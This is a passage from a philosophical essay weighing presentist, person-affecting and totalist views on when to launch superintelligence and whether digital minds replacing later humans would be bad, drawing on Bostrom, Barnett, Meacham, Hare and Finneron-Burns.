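The left side is the safety gained by waiting. The right side is the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small correction because a year spent waiting is still a year of life.

The formula implies that present people should wait until the risk has fallen to a certain level, which doesn't depend on how high the risk was to begin with. The table gives this level for four rates of progress, and the length of the wait for two starting levels of risk.

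| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the third row, the best policy for present people is to launch when there is still a 19 per cent chance that everyone will die. Another twenty years of research would cut that chance to about 2 per cent, but about 39 per cent of present people would die before they could benefit from the extra safety. Someone who cared about the species for its own sake would think the extra safety well worth the twenty-year wait.

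Discounting the future makes present people more cautious in this model. If each year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, the centuries that a successful launch would add shrink in value, while the next few decades keep most of theirs. If waiting would bring no safety progress, the highest risk at which launching at once is still best for them falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3.

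But discounting can also shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon. With the same 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. If people also value each additional year less the more years they already expect, it rises to 8.4 years. These adjustments change the dates a good deal, but they don't give present people a reason to wait until the risk is close to zero.

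In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research moves fastest once researchers can study the finished system directly. Under many of the model's settings, present people do best if developers build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by driving the work into secret military programmes. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

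Even a little concern for later generations can make the best wait before launch much longer. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the waits on the assumption that present people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to help secure the future. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Present people could still expect about 1,008 more years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6. A presentist who counts only present people's years of life has no reason to ask for this modest sacrifice, even though in this case it removes about two-thirds of the danger to the species.

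### Why total utilitarians put safety first

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) compared the same two concerns, speed and safety, from both perspectives. He estimated that if people settled the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, and used its stars to run simulated human minds, each century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ possible lives. For a total utilitarian, even a tiny change in the chance of ever getting there still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and we can only affect delays of years or decades. Cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

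For a person-affecting utilitarian, if present people will all be dead before anyone settles the galaxies, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. That would be a huge disaster, but in the same range as world poverty or disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit from settlement, they have more to lose from both extinction and delay. Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

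The two papers are therefore consistent. The 2026 paper works out in detail the half of the argument that the 2003 paper treated briefly. The 2003 paper starts from a broader person-affecting view, which also counts people who will come to exist. But Bostrom notes that including them makes little difference, because our choices change who is conceived. He mentions embryos and fetuses that already exist as exceptions.

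*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also found that the two points of view justify different levels of risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

The presentist would risk the survival of the human species so that people alive now can live longer, while the total utilitarian would protect the future but accept digital minds in place of later humans. The goal in the 2003 paper is the survival of intelligent life that began on Earth, and most of the lives at stake are simulated. Bostrom estimated that the same region could support about 10²³ biological humans, which means roughly a million billion times fewer lives per century than with simulated people. A safe transition to a purely digital civilisation would therefore satisfy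 the total utilitarian better than a safe future full of biological humans.

### Replacement by children and replacement by machines

Barnett invented the word "shumanity" for all the humans alive now, and he uses "humanity" for all the humans who could ever exist. In the ordinary course of events, everyone in shumanity grows old and dies, and the next generation takes over with values of its own. Humanity continues, but without those people or their particular values.

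Barnett asks whether it would be much worse if AI systems took over instead of human successors. He counts the death of present people as a great loss in both cases. But he claims that either way something new takes our place and continues some form of value, and that from an impartial standpoint it isn't obvious that human successors would be much better than artificial ones.

Barnett's opponent in the debate replied that our successors' values matter, and that our grandchildren are far more likely than an AI system to care about what we care about because they share our genes and culture. Barnett answered that future AI systems would not be a random sample of possible minds, since people would train them on human writing. Neither had much evidence about what such systems would value. But the opponent's reply also moves away from the interests of present people, because if only their welfare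 counts, it makes no difference who shares their values after they die.

The comparison with ordinary turnover leaves out when people die, which matters to a presentist. Children replace their parents over decades, and most parents live out a normal life. If a hostile AI killed everyone next year, present people would lose most of the life they could have expected. As in St. Jules's example, a presentist objects to the early deaths but not to the replacement itself.

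Barnett also used the interests of shumanity to assess pausing AI for ten years. About 68 million people would die in an average year of the pause, so if AI could have produced the medicine to save them, the pause would cause about 680 million deaths, or 8.3 per cent of everyone alive. He compared this with a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. One per cent of the world's population is about 82 million people, so on these numbers the pause would cause eight times as many deaths among present people as it would be expected to prevent. Even a two-year pause with the same effect on the risk would cause more deaths than it prevented.

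The answer depends almost entirely on how much a pause would reduce the risk. Barnett took the 2 per cent figure from something his opponent had written years earlier, and the opponent explained that it was a lower bound, chosen because it was easy to defend. The opponent expected a pause to cut the risk by well over one percentage point a year, and agreed that pausing would be a mistake if the cut were smaller than that and future lives counted for nothing. A ten-year pause that cut the risk by ten percentage points would save an expected 820 million present lives and lose 680 million.

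The 680 million is also close to the most deaths a pause could allow, because it assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the first day. If AI could have prevented only half of them, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the risk by about four percentage points. Presentism therefore doesn't settle whether to pause, but it makes the decision depend on a few percentage points of risk. For the total utilitarian of 2003, a reduction of even a hundredth of a point would justify ten years' delay many times over.

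### Who takes the risk and who gets the years

Average life expectancy doesn't show how the years are distributed among people. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that we could understand the risk of catastrophe more generally as the share of humanity we should expect to die. A forum reader pointed out that, under the simplest model, killing 97 per cent of people today would then count as an improvement if it gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 more years each. Since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42.

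Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous. The reader then compared it with the original gamble, which carries a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies and a 3 per cent chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the first deal could have children, whereas the gamble would probably leave no survivors. So if we refuse the first deal, it seems we should refuse the gamble too.

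In replies to readers of the forum version, Bostrom says he meant the model to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97 per cent, not that such a high risk is acceptable. He adds that going out to kill a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The first deal also leaves people with very unequal lives, which some would count against it.

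These replies seem fair, since someone can hold a person-affecting principle and still forbid killing or care about how benefits are shared. But a presentist can't appeal to the most obvious advantage of the first deal, that the human species would survive it, because on that view the survivors' future children don't count when we choose.

The average also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest risk that present people as a group should accept would fall from 97 per cent to roughly one in 80,000.

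Even if everyone gets the treatment, the young and the old want different launch dates. Someone with 60 years left can wait longer than someone with 10. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives the first person a best wait of almost 13 years, until the risk is about 13 per cent. The second person's best wait is only 4 months, with a launch at 48 per cent. One reader complained that the paper effectively reflected the interests of someone over sixty with cancer and no family.

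Bostrom devotes a section to this conflict. He observes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If we give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, the best date for the group as a whole is probably earlier. It would be later if life beyond about seventy added little value, but he thinks this seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

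The same reader objected that the young might get their longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that people should wait longer if ordinary medicine greatly reduces the death rate, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. For a person of 25, that estimate could easily decide whether to favour waiting. Barnett's opponent, who was in their mid-twenties, thought a pause would be worthwhile for someone of that age. Barnett replied that an American man of 25 has about a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before 45, which was close to Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in the same period.

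The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the whole enterprise. He finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work drew so much attention to the far future, now leaves future generations out. He thinks Bostrom has set himself up for a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that a particular moral view implies we should. Bostrom said in the forum discussion that he would not endorse that view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a better one.

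The charge has some force, since the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if we leave out everyone who does not yet exist. A failed operation kills one patient, while a failed launch would also kill the patient's children and prevent all their descendants. But this criticism of the wording doesn't affect the conditional claim, which is what matters for whether presentism protects the species.

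Häggström also points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks that nobody should take such a momentous step without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That requirement would protect present people against a gamble they don't want. But only living people can vote, so if most of them wanted the gamble, a referendum would give later humans no more protection than the formula does.

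### Present people with very long lives

Gustafsson and Kosonen ask what follows if people alive now have a serious chance of living into the far future, which they define as starting 100 years from now. They call *prudential longtermism* true of a person if our effect on that person's expected well-being depends mainly on what our acts do in the far future. A strong version says that the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the next century. To test the strong version, they ask whether the person can expect at least 10,000 times as many years of life after the next 100 years as during them.

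Curing ageing would not be enough for the strong version, because people would still die in accidents, and to meet the test their yearly risk of death could be no more than one in a million. Uploading, which means running a scan of a person's brain on a computer, might remove most ordinary causes of death. But a simulated person who lives for a million years may eventually forget almost everything about the person who was scanned, and it isn't clear how much the scanned person should care about someone so distant.

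On one view that Gustafsson and Kosonen consider, memory and similar connections determine how much a later self matters to an earlier one, and the strength of the connection over several years is found by multiplying together its strength over each year. If a fraction *w* survives each year, and every year of life is equally good, then an endless life is worth only *w*/(1 − *w*) years to the person at the start. That is 9 years if 90 per cent survives each year, and 99 years if 99 per cent does. The strong version would require people to keep 99.9999 per cent of their psychology from each year to the next. Running more and more copies could avoid this limit, since the number of copies might grow faster than the connection to each of them fades.

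Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of all this working could make the strong version true of some people alive today. The distant future would then matter most on a person-affecting view. It would also matter most under a rule of minimising the strongest complaint anyone could have, since nobody could lose more than a person who might have lived for a million years. But the priorities of a person-affecting view would still differ from those of a concern for humanity. More money would go into life extension, and Gustafsson and Kosonen say that greater existential risks from AI would be acceptable, because faster progress gives present people a better chance of living long enough to benefit.

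Present people would have a better reason to be careful about superintelligence once they had their long lives. Under Bostrom's inequality, the acceptable risk is zero if a superintelligence could neither lower the yearly risk of death further nor improve life. Extinction in 2500 would also be a disaster for people who expected to live to 3000. So curing ageing first would bring the interests of present people and the survival of the species much closer together. They still would not quite coincide, because the same inequality would allow a risk of up to 50 per cent if a superintelligence could double the quality of those long lives.

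Long lives would also make present people rivals of later humans. In the dam example, a presentist government today has no reason to save any of the dam's power for the twenty-third century. If today's citizens expected to be alive then, the government would have a strong reason to save power, but it would be saving it for them rather than for humans born later.

### Who is alive now?

"People alive now" could mean everyone alive today, in which case we would judge every later decision by what it did for those same people. It could also mean whoever is alive when we make each decision. The two meanings are equivalent for a single decision, but they can differ for policies on AI, energy and space, which would involve many decisions over a long time.

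Fixing the list of people who count to those alive now soon has absurd results. Someone born in 2030 would still count for nothing in 2060, at the age of thirty. The people on the list should also accept greater risks as they aged, whatever the effect on younger people. If the risk fell by 10 per cent a year, they should launch at a risk of 19 per cent when they had 40 years left, but at 48 per cent when the survivors had 10 years left. The list would be empty in a little over a century unless somebody cured ageing, in which case the people on it would have a permanent privilege over everyone born later. Presentists count people because they exist and their lives can go well or badly, and this is as true of the thirty-year-old in 2060 as of anyone on the list.

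So presentists should update whom they count, as suggested by their own definition, which refers to those who exist at the time of the choice. In the basic model, this doesn't lead to endless delay, though one of Bostrom's forum readers thought it would. If the best wait is three years now, and we run the model again next year for the people then alive, the risk will have fallen. As long as average remaining life expectancy is still 40 years, the right level of risk for launching will be the same, so the best wait will be two years, not another three. Bostrom does worry about a related case, in which the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and each new group has its own reasons for putting off the launch.

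Updating the list protects later humans only against decisions that can still be reversed when they arrive. For example, the country has promised to give the computing centre the dam's power in 120 years. If nobody has built the centre by then, the humans alive at the time can cancel the promise to protect their own interests. But updating doesn't help them if the country has already demolished the dam, and if humanity has died out, there are no later humans to add to the list.

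Updating also gives each generation a reason to restrict the next one's choices. Present people know that voters in 2060 will count people who are not yet alive, and may want to undo a policy that was good for the people of 2026. A presentist government could therefore serve its citizens by making the policy hard to undo. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality. If ten generations in a row each took a 19 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would have about one chance in eight of surviving them all.

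The greatest difficulty with using presentism against digital minds is that an updated list of present people has to include them once they exist. Suppose a company starts with a million digital minds and their number doubles every year. After 13 years there are more than 8 billion, about as many as there are humans today. A presentist had no reason to create any of them for their own sake, but each year's decisions have to take account of all those created in earlier years. After 13 years they would make up about half of the people who count. In the fourteenth year, the digital minds could easily win a dispute over the dam that humans would have won in the first.

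Present people can foresee this, and if the digital minds would compete with them for resources, presentism gives them a reason not to let the company start. But it gives them no such reason if the competition would begin only after they die, or if the digital minds would do enough useful work in the meantime to make up for it. They could then rationally approve the first million, and humans born later would share the list with the digital minds from the start, unless someone had already set resources aside for humans.

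The obvious way to avoid this is to add new humans to the list but no new digital minds. Later humans would then have priority over digital minds from birth. But a baby born in 2040 and a digital mind that began running on the same day would have existed for equally long, so the reason for treating them differently would have to be something about being human, not the priority of existing people.

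## Can the next generation or the species be the one who benefits?

Parents save for grandchildren they do not have yet, and governments say they are building railways for the next generation. Neither has a particular child in mind. Perhaps a defender of later humans can think in the same way. Our choices change which individuals will exist, but if the next generation or the species remains the same thing whoever belongs to it, it might be better off in one future than in another, and a person-affecting principle could count that benefit.

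### Whoever comes next

A description such as "the next generation" seems to stay the same, because somebody will fit it whatever we choose. Parfit saw that "her child" can work like this, but he thought this sense had no moral importance. Caspar Hare disagreed in *Voices from Another World* (2007), and Harrington (2022) defends Hare's proposal in *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem*. A choice is worse *de re* for a child if it makes that particular child worse off. It is worse *de dicto* for "her child" if the child she has is worse off than the child she would otherwise have had, even if they are different children.

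Often there is no reason to care about the *de dicto* sense. Hare repeats Narveson's joke in which Zsa Zsa says she can keep her husband young almost forever by getting a new one every five years. Someone who befriends a cancer patient makes "my newest friend" sicker in this sense, but does nothing wrong. A general who joins the winning side mid-battle improves the fortunes of "his army" without showing any skill.

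Hare's example of someone who ought to care is Tess, a state safety officer whose job is to protect people in car accidents. She makes drivers wear seat belts, and a year later injuries are less severe. But accidents depend on split-second timing, and a driver who stops to fasten a belt pulls out a few seconds later. So most of last year's victims would not have had an accident without her law. She has made those people worse off, yet she has clearly done her job well, because the victims, whoever they are, are less badly hurt than the victims would have been without the law.

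On Harrington's reading, Hare sets two conditions for a duty like Tess's. She must have a special responsibility for whoever fits the description, and concern for particular individuals must be unable to guide her instead. A mother deciding when to conceive meets both. Present people might meet them too, if they have a responsibility for the next generation. The fall from 60 to 20 in the earlier example would then be worse for "the humans of the next century", even though it is worse for no particular human.

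Tess is a weak model for such a duty, however, because everyone on her roads already exists. Valentina Urbanek argues, as Harrington reports, that Tess's duty is really to the drivers. Her law protects each driver better, so it helps particular people. Nobody can help the drivers of 2200 in this way, because who they will be depends on our choices.

Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, describes a man who hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets the timer for six years. The bomb kills children who were not born when he hid it. The harm is terrible but seems to be of an ordinary kind, since each child who dies would otherwise have lived, though the bomber doesn't know who they will be. The case of digital minds is different, because even someone who knew the name of every later human could not find one who lives at 20 but would otherwise have lived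 at 60.

### Filling the role with someone better off

Boonin points out that Tess's duty is ambiguous. She might have to ensure that whoever has an accident loses as little health as possible, or is as healthy as possible afterwards. On the second reading, Tess could better fulfil her duty by steering accidents towards athletes. That seems absurd, so Boonin concludes that her duty is about losses. But a child conceived with a disease hasn't lost any health, so a duty about losses doesn't help in cases of conception.

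Boonin also imagines a newly licensed doctor who has room for only half the people who apply to be patients. A doctor who had to make "my patients" as healthy as possible would turn away the sick.

A duty to make the next generation as well off as possible goes wrong in the same way. Suppose either two humans or two digital minds will succeed us, and the humans would have a welfare level of 60 and the digital minds 70. "The next generation" is better off if the digital minds fill that role. Someone acting on this duty would therefore replace humanity, for the same reason that Boonin's doctor would turn away the sick and Zsa Zsa changes husbands.

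Räsänen replies that how healthy the victims end up can matter when the chooser knows how healthy the possible victims are to begin with. In his example, a water inspector named Lisa has to send infected water to one of two districts, because otherwise it will reach both. In the rich district, each person who falls ill drops from 100 to 90 on a health scale. In the poor one, each drops from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks Lisa should choose the rich district, where the losses are greater but the victims end up healthier. That is probably the right choice, but a concern for the worst off explains it without any special duty to "the victims". Lisa is also choosing among people who all already exist.

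Räsänen accepts that the doctor need not choose the healthiest patients, and uses the Asymmetry to argue that creating a child is more like Lisa's case than the doctor's, because protecting people from harm matters more than benefiting them when we decide whom to create. But this doesn't support choosing the two humans at 60. If parents harm "their child" by having a worse-off child when they could have had a better-off one, we would harm "the next generation" by choosing humans when digital minds would be better off.

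We could exclude digital minds by saying that our duty is to the next generation *of humans*, but we would then have to defend that description. Narveson's king of Fervia exploited the fact that Martians could come to count as "Fervians", and digital minds could just as easily count as "our successors" or "the country's inhabitants". Hare's requirement of a special responsibility narrows the choice of description a little. Parents are responsible for their own children, who have so far all been human. But an engineer who creates a digital mind would seem to have a similar responsibility for it, and a government is responsible for whoever lives under its laws. These responsibilities come from creating or governing someone, and neither requires belonging to the same species.

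If no more humans are born, nobody fits the description "the next generation of humans", so there is nobody under it to be badly off. In the same way, a woman who decides to have no children has not made things worse for "her child". The repaired duty therefore gives us a reason not to let later humans live at 20 when others could have lived at 60, but no reason to object if digital minds replace later humans altogether.

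### Pairing people across futures

Another way to keep a beneficiary constant is to pair each person in one future with a *counterpart* in the other. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012), proposes four rules for doing this:

1. Nobody has more than one counterpart in another future, and no two people share a counterpart.
2. Anyone who exists before the choice is paired with someone who has exactly the same history up to that point.
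3. The pairing includes as many people as possible, which is why Meacham calls it *saturating*.
4. Among the pairings that satisfy the other rules, we use one that makes the option do the least harm.

An option's total harm is the sum of the shortfalls of everyone who would exist if we chose it. A person's shortfall is how far they fall below their peak, which is the highest level that they or any of their counterparts reach under the available options. If they have no counterpart under an option, their level there counts as zero. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

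Meacham applies this to Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl who can have a child now, with well-being at level 5, or wait until she is 21 and have a different child, with well-being at level 10. The pairing rules make the two children counterparts, so having the child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none. She therefore ought to wait. Meacham concedes that a critic might call the view only "person-affecting-ish", but thinks it would be interesting under any name if it solved Parfit's problems.

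The view is attractive to anyone worried about a vast digital population, because extra people with good lives count neither for nor against an option unless the pairing includes them. Copying a happy digital mind a trillion times therefore can't outweigh a loss to someone else, though it could on totalism.

But Meacham's rules don't require a human's counterpart to be human. Meacham takes as given which beings matter morally, and pairs all of them. If digital minds matter, they can be counterparts of humans, and vice versa.

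Suppose that two later humans will each have a welfare level of 60 if we create no digital minds, and that present people fare the same whatever we choose. The table compares this future with three ways of creating digital minds. In each pair of numbers, the first is the harm done by creating digital minds and the second is the harm done by not creating them.

| What happens if we create digital minds | Humans and digital minds can be paired | Humans can be paired only with humans |
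|---|---|---|
| Two humans at 20, four digital minds at 40 | Do not create them, 40 to 0 | Do not create them, 80 to 0 |
| Two humans at 20, four digital minds at 65 | Either is permissible, 0 to 0 | Do not create them, 80 to 0 |
| No later humans, two digital minds at 70 | Create them, 0 to 20 | Either is permissible, 0 to 0 |

In the middle row, the later humans are as badly off as in the top row, but with unrestricted pairing they no longer have a complaint. The future with digital minds contains six people and the other only two, so four of the six have no counterpart. The fourth rule selects the pairing that minimises the harm done by creating the digital minds. It therefore pairs the humans at 60 with two of the digital minds at 65, who do not fall short of them. This leaves the humans at 20 with no counterparts to fall short of, so they do not count as harmed.

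In the bottom row, unrestricted pairing even requires us to replace humanity, because each human at 60 falls ten points short of a digital counterpart at 70 if we create no digital minds, while nobody falls short if we do.

### Should a human's counterpart be human?

Meacham allows for further rules that would make the pairs more natural, so a defender of humans could add the one in the right-hand column. One argument for that rule comes from the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterparts, on which Meacham builds. In that theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" means that some counterpart of Bob is a plumber, and "Bob is essentially human" means that all his counterparts are human. So if every human is essentially human, no digital mind can be a human's counterpart, and if every digital mind is essentially digital, no human can be a digital mind's counterpart.

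However, many philosophers think it is just as essential to Bob that he came from a particular egg and sperm. Meacham has to ignore this to pair the girl's two possible children as counterparts. Someone who ignores origins in order to pair as many people as possible needs a further reason to require that counterparts belong to the same species.

Similarity doesn't obviously give us a reason to favour future humans over digital minds. A digital mind that grew up speaking English and reading Jane Austen might have more in common with a human of 2100 than a human born in 2600 would. A defender of humans could reply that having a human body matters more than sharing a language and literature, and that a human childhood and growing old shape everything else in a human life. That view of human lives is reasonable, but it would take a good deal of argument to show that it should settle who can complain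 about whom.

Meacham also says that we may judge a pairing partly by whether it gives plausible verdicts when combined with the right moral theory. So we could adopt the human rule because it protects later humans in the top two rows. But then we would be accepting the rule partly because it gives later humans priority over digital minds, so we couldn't also use it to justify that priority.

The new human rule's position in the list also matters. If it only chooses between pairings that are already as large as possible, it gives the right-hand verdicts in the top two rows, but in the bottom row we must still replace humanity. This is because the third rule requires pairing the two humans with the two digital minds, which includes more people than leaving all four unpaired. The human rule avoids this only if it comes before the third. Even then, replacing humanity is just as good as not replacing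 it, because later humans who never exist cannot fall short of anything.

Meacham's view can require us to have no successors at all. In one of Meacham's examples, we can create nobody, two people at welfare levels 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9. The person at 5 in the first pair has a counterpart at 6 in the second, and the person at 9 in the second pair has a counterpart at 10 in the first. Creating either pair therefore does one unit of harm, while creating nobody does none. If two policies for the next century were each slightly better than the other for some later humans and slightly worse for others, and present people did not mind having no children, only extinction would be permissible on this view.

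Meacham thinks this verdict seems strange only because we are tempted to compare the options two at a time. If only one of the two pairs were available, we would be free to create them or not. On human extinction, Meacham replies that our reactions are mixed up with considerations unrelated to well-being, including a belief that the survival of the species is valuable in itself. That may be right, but then anyone who wants to protect humanity needs a reason that doesn't depend on the pairing.

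### Could extinction harm the species?

The human species exists already, although most of its future members do not. In this respect it differs from both later humans and digital minds, and it might give a person-affecting principle the existing beneficiary it needs:

1. The human species exists now and will go on existing for at least a while whatever we choose.
2. Ending would be worse for the species than continuing.
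3. We owe more to what exists than to what we might create.
4. So we have a reason to keep the species going that we do not have to create digital minds.

Presentists and necessitarians could both use this argument if they were willing to count species as well as people. It doesn't depend on any later human having a complaint. Its weak point is the second premise, since many things that can end, such as thunderstorms, cannot be better or worse off.

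People talk as if species had interests. When conservationists say that a contagious cancer is bad for the Tasmanian devil, they mean the species, not only the devils that catch it. What is good for a species can be bad for some of its members, as when wardens kill infected animals to save the rest. A species also behaves a little like an organism, in that it keeps its general form while replacing its parts and adapts when conditions change. Plants are not conscious, but it makes sense to say that drought is bad for an oak. If an oak can have interests without feelings, perhaps a species can too.

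The comparison with an oak is weaker than it looks, because the members of a species do not work together to keep it going. An oak's roots and leaves work together to keep the tree alive because oaks whose parts did so left more descendants. A salmon swims upstream because past salmon that did so had more offspring, and it would still swim upstream if the river already had too many salmon. Salmon also compete with one another for mates and nesting sites, which would be unusual for the parts of a single organism. On this view, a species has no aim of its own that could succeed or fail, and "good for the species" is shorthand for how many members there are and how likely they are to have descendants.

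Selection may sometimes act on groups of animals or even whole species, so the biological argument might not completely rule out species interests. But if species have interests, then presumably the smallpox virus does too. It also exists now, in a few laboratory freezers, and hardly anyone thinks that destroying those stocks would wrong it. We would need a reason to give the human species' interests more weight, and the likely candidates are facts about humans, such as their ability to think and suffer, which digital minds are supposed to share.

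The argument would also lose its advantage once people had created digital minds that could copy or redesign themselves. Those minds would also form an existing lineage that could end or continue, and the third premise would apply to it in the same way.

### Lasting longer and being better off

Even if a species can have interests, lasting longer may not be one of them. A longer life is usually good for a person because the extra years contain friendships, pleasures and projects that are good for that person. Ten more years in a coma would contain none of these, and a mountain does not benefit from lasting another million years.

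An extra million years of human history would contain many good things, but they would be good for the humans living then. If we count those benefits, we are again counting benefits to contingent people, and the lives of digital minds count on the same terms. Without those benefits, the only thing left for the species is its continued existence.

Suppose humanity can have either a population of 10 billion for 1,000 years or a population of 10,000 for a million years, with lives of the same quality. The large population gives humans 10 trillion years of life in total, while the small one gives them 10 billion. The small population is a thousand times better for the species if lasting longer is what is good for it, but a thousand times worse if what matters is the good that humans get out of living.

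If the species' only interest is in surviving, that interest also gives us little reason to oppose the computing centre. The owners could satisfy it by setting aside a valley for 10,000 humans and guarding it for a million years, while using everything else to run digital minds. Someone who objects to this arrangement must want more for later humans than survival, and must explain for whose sake they want it.

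### Nations, peoples and languages

A defender of the species might reply that we recognize interests like these in other cases. A treaty can be good for France for two hundred years, although no French person lives that long. Citizens pay off debts that earlier generations ran up. A government can wrong a people by taking its land, and that people's descendants may be owed something.

Much of this depends on institutions that the human species doesn't have. France has courts, a treasury and procedures for deciding what to do. It can sign a treaty, break it and apologise. When we say a treaty served France's interests, we can often point to aims its governments adopted. A people without a state may still have councils or customs through which its members act together. Humanity as a whole has few such arrangements. It might acquire more, but then an interest in keeping them going would belong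 to an institution that digital minds could join.

A language is a better comparison, because it can die out without anybody planning it. Suppose the last speakers of a language live out their lives in comfort while their children happily speak another. Nobody may be worse off overall. Many people would still think that something valuable had been lost, but they don't need to think that losing its speakers was bad *for the language*. They can think that the language was worth having, or that its speakers had good reason to want it to continue. The same could be true of the human species.

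Languages and nations also take in newcomers. Someone born in Hanoi can become French, and a child of any ancestry can learn Welsh. If we wanted to preserve a culture or a political community, digital minds who spoke its language and kept its laws might carry it on. So the comparison gives some support for caring about things that outlast their members, but it does little to explain why the members must be biologically human.

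Barnett distinguishes humanity from the humans alive now. He criticises people who value the human species above its individual members, comparing them to a nationalist who cares more about the nation's survival than about the welfare of everyone who lives there. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in arguments about AI to see whether the arguments still sound fair.

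The charge is a good one against anyone who would sacrifice living people to an abstraction, but it is less damaging to someone who gives the species some weight alongside its members. A person can care about the survival of the Welsh language without thinking that it matters more than the Welsh people. Barnett allows that people may value the continuation of the species as a moral preference of their own, but he thinks they should present it as an additional premise, not as a consequence of impartial concern for welfare. He seems to be right about that, since counting everyone's welfare equally doesn't imply a species interest or a love of humanity.

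### What would have to survive?

We need to know what would count as humanity surviving before we ask whether it should. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns compares three definitions. The first, a dictionary definition, is all living humans taken together, so humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. The second is what humans can do, such as reasoning, making art and living well, whoever does these things. The third requires both, so only biological humans who reason, have a culture and flourish would count.

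Finneron-Burns tests these definitions on several cases. In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but cannot rebuild the population. In *The Stupid Virus*, everyone survives but loses the ability to reason. In *Hell on Earth*, every human leads a wretched life, perhaps under a world dictatorship. In the last case, no biological humans remain, but either uploaded human minds or conscious AI systems live happily and continue science and culture.

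| What humanity is | Last Man Standing | The Stupid Virus | Hell on Earth | Uploads or AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living humans | Survives | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Human capacities and flourishing | Ends | Ends | Ends | Survives |
| Both together | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |

The dictionary definition of humanity is simple, but it implies that humanity would succeed even if the only survivors were two desperate people, or eight billion who cannot reason. Finneron-Burns doubts that this would comfort anyone who worries about extinction. Writers on extinction often seem to mean something more than a set of living people. Finneron-Burns observes that the philosopher Toby Ord's phrase "our potential" includes her, although she expects to live only about 43 more years and to make no scientific discoveries.

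If humanity is defined by its capacities, it can continue without humans. Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to, and Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that began on Earth. Finneron-Burns infers that such writers care about what humans have done or could do, rather than about humans themselves. She reports that Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial minds would have much better lives, we should bring about our own extinction to free resources for them. In the dam case, this definition would allow a computing centre full of digital scientists and musicians to secure humanity's future even if there were no later humans.

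Finneron-Burns prefers the definition that requires both, and concludes that replacement by machines would end humanity even if they could do everything humans can. To explain why bodies matter, she draws on a distinction from Bernard Williams. It can matter to us whether humans or robots write symphonies, because we feel a kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

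That is a better reason than any from descriptions or pairings, since it is at least about being human. But it appeals to what living humans care about, not to anything that is good for humanity. We can use a definition to decide when humanity has ended without showing that its ending is bad for it, or bad at all. Finneron-Burns says that on her account it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, because someone could agree that humanity ends either way and still think that a universe of happy machines is better than an empty one.

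Including flourishing in the definition also implies that if a world dictatorship made everyone wretched for fifty years and then fell, humanity would have ended when the misery began and returned when it stopped. Most people would say instead that humanity had survived a terrible time. It seems more natural to treat flourishing as part of what makes humanity worth preserving than as part of what humanity is. Finneron-Burns considers this alternative when she discusses the philosopher Johann Frick, who says we have reason to preserve humanity in a flourishing state.

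Finneron-Burns ends by arguing that if humanity is something separate from the individuals who belong to it, its good can conflict with theirs. This matters for anyone who began from the interests of existing people. Her example is climate change. If it threatens extinction, living people could help humanity last longer by giving up meat, travel and household appliances, but the sacrifice might in theory be great enough to make them suffer. She isn't sure whether the value of humanity could ever outweigh such suffering.

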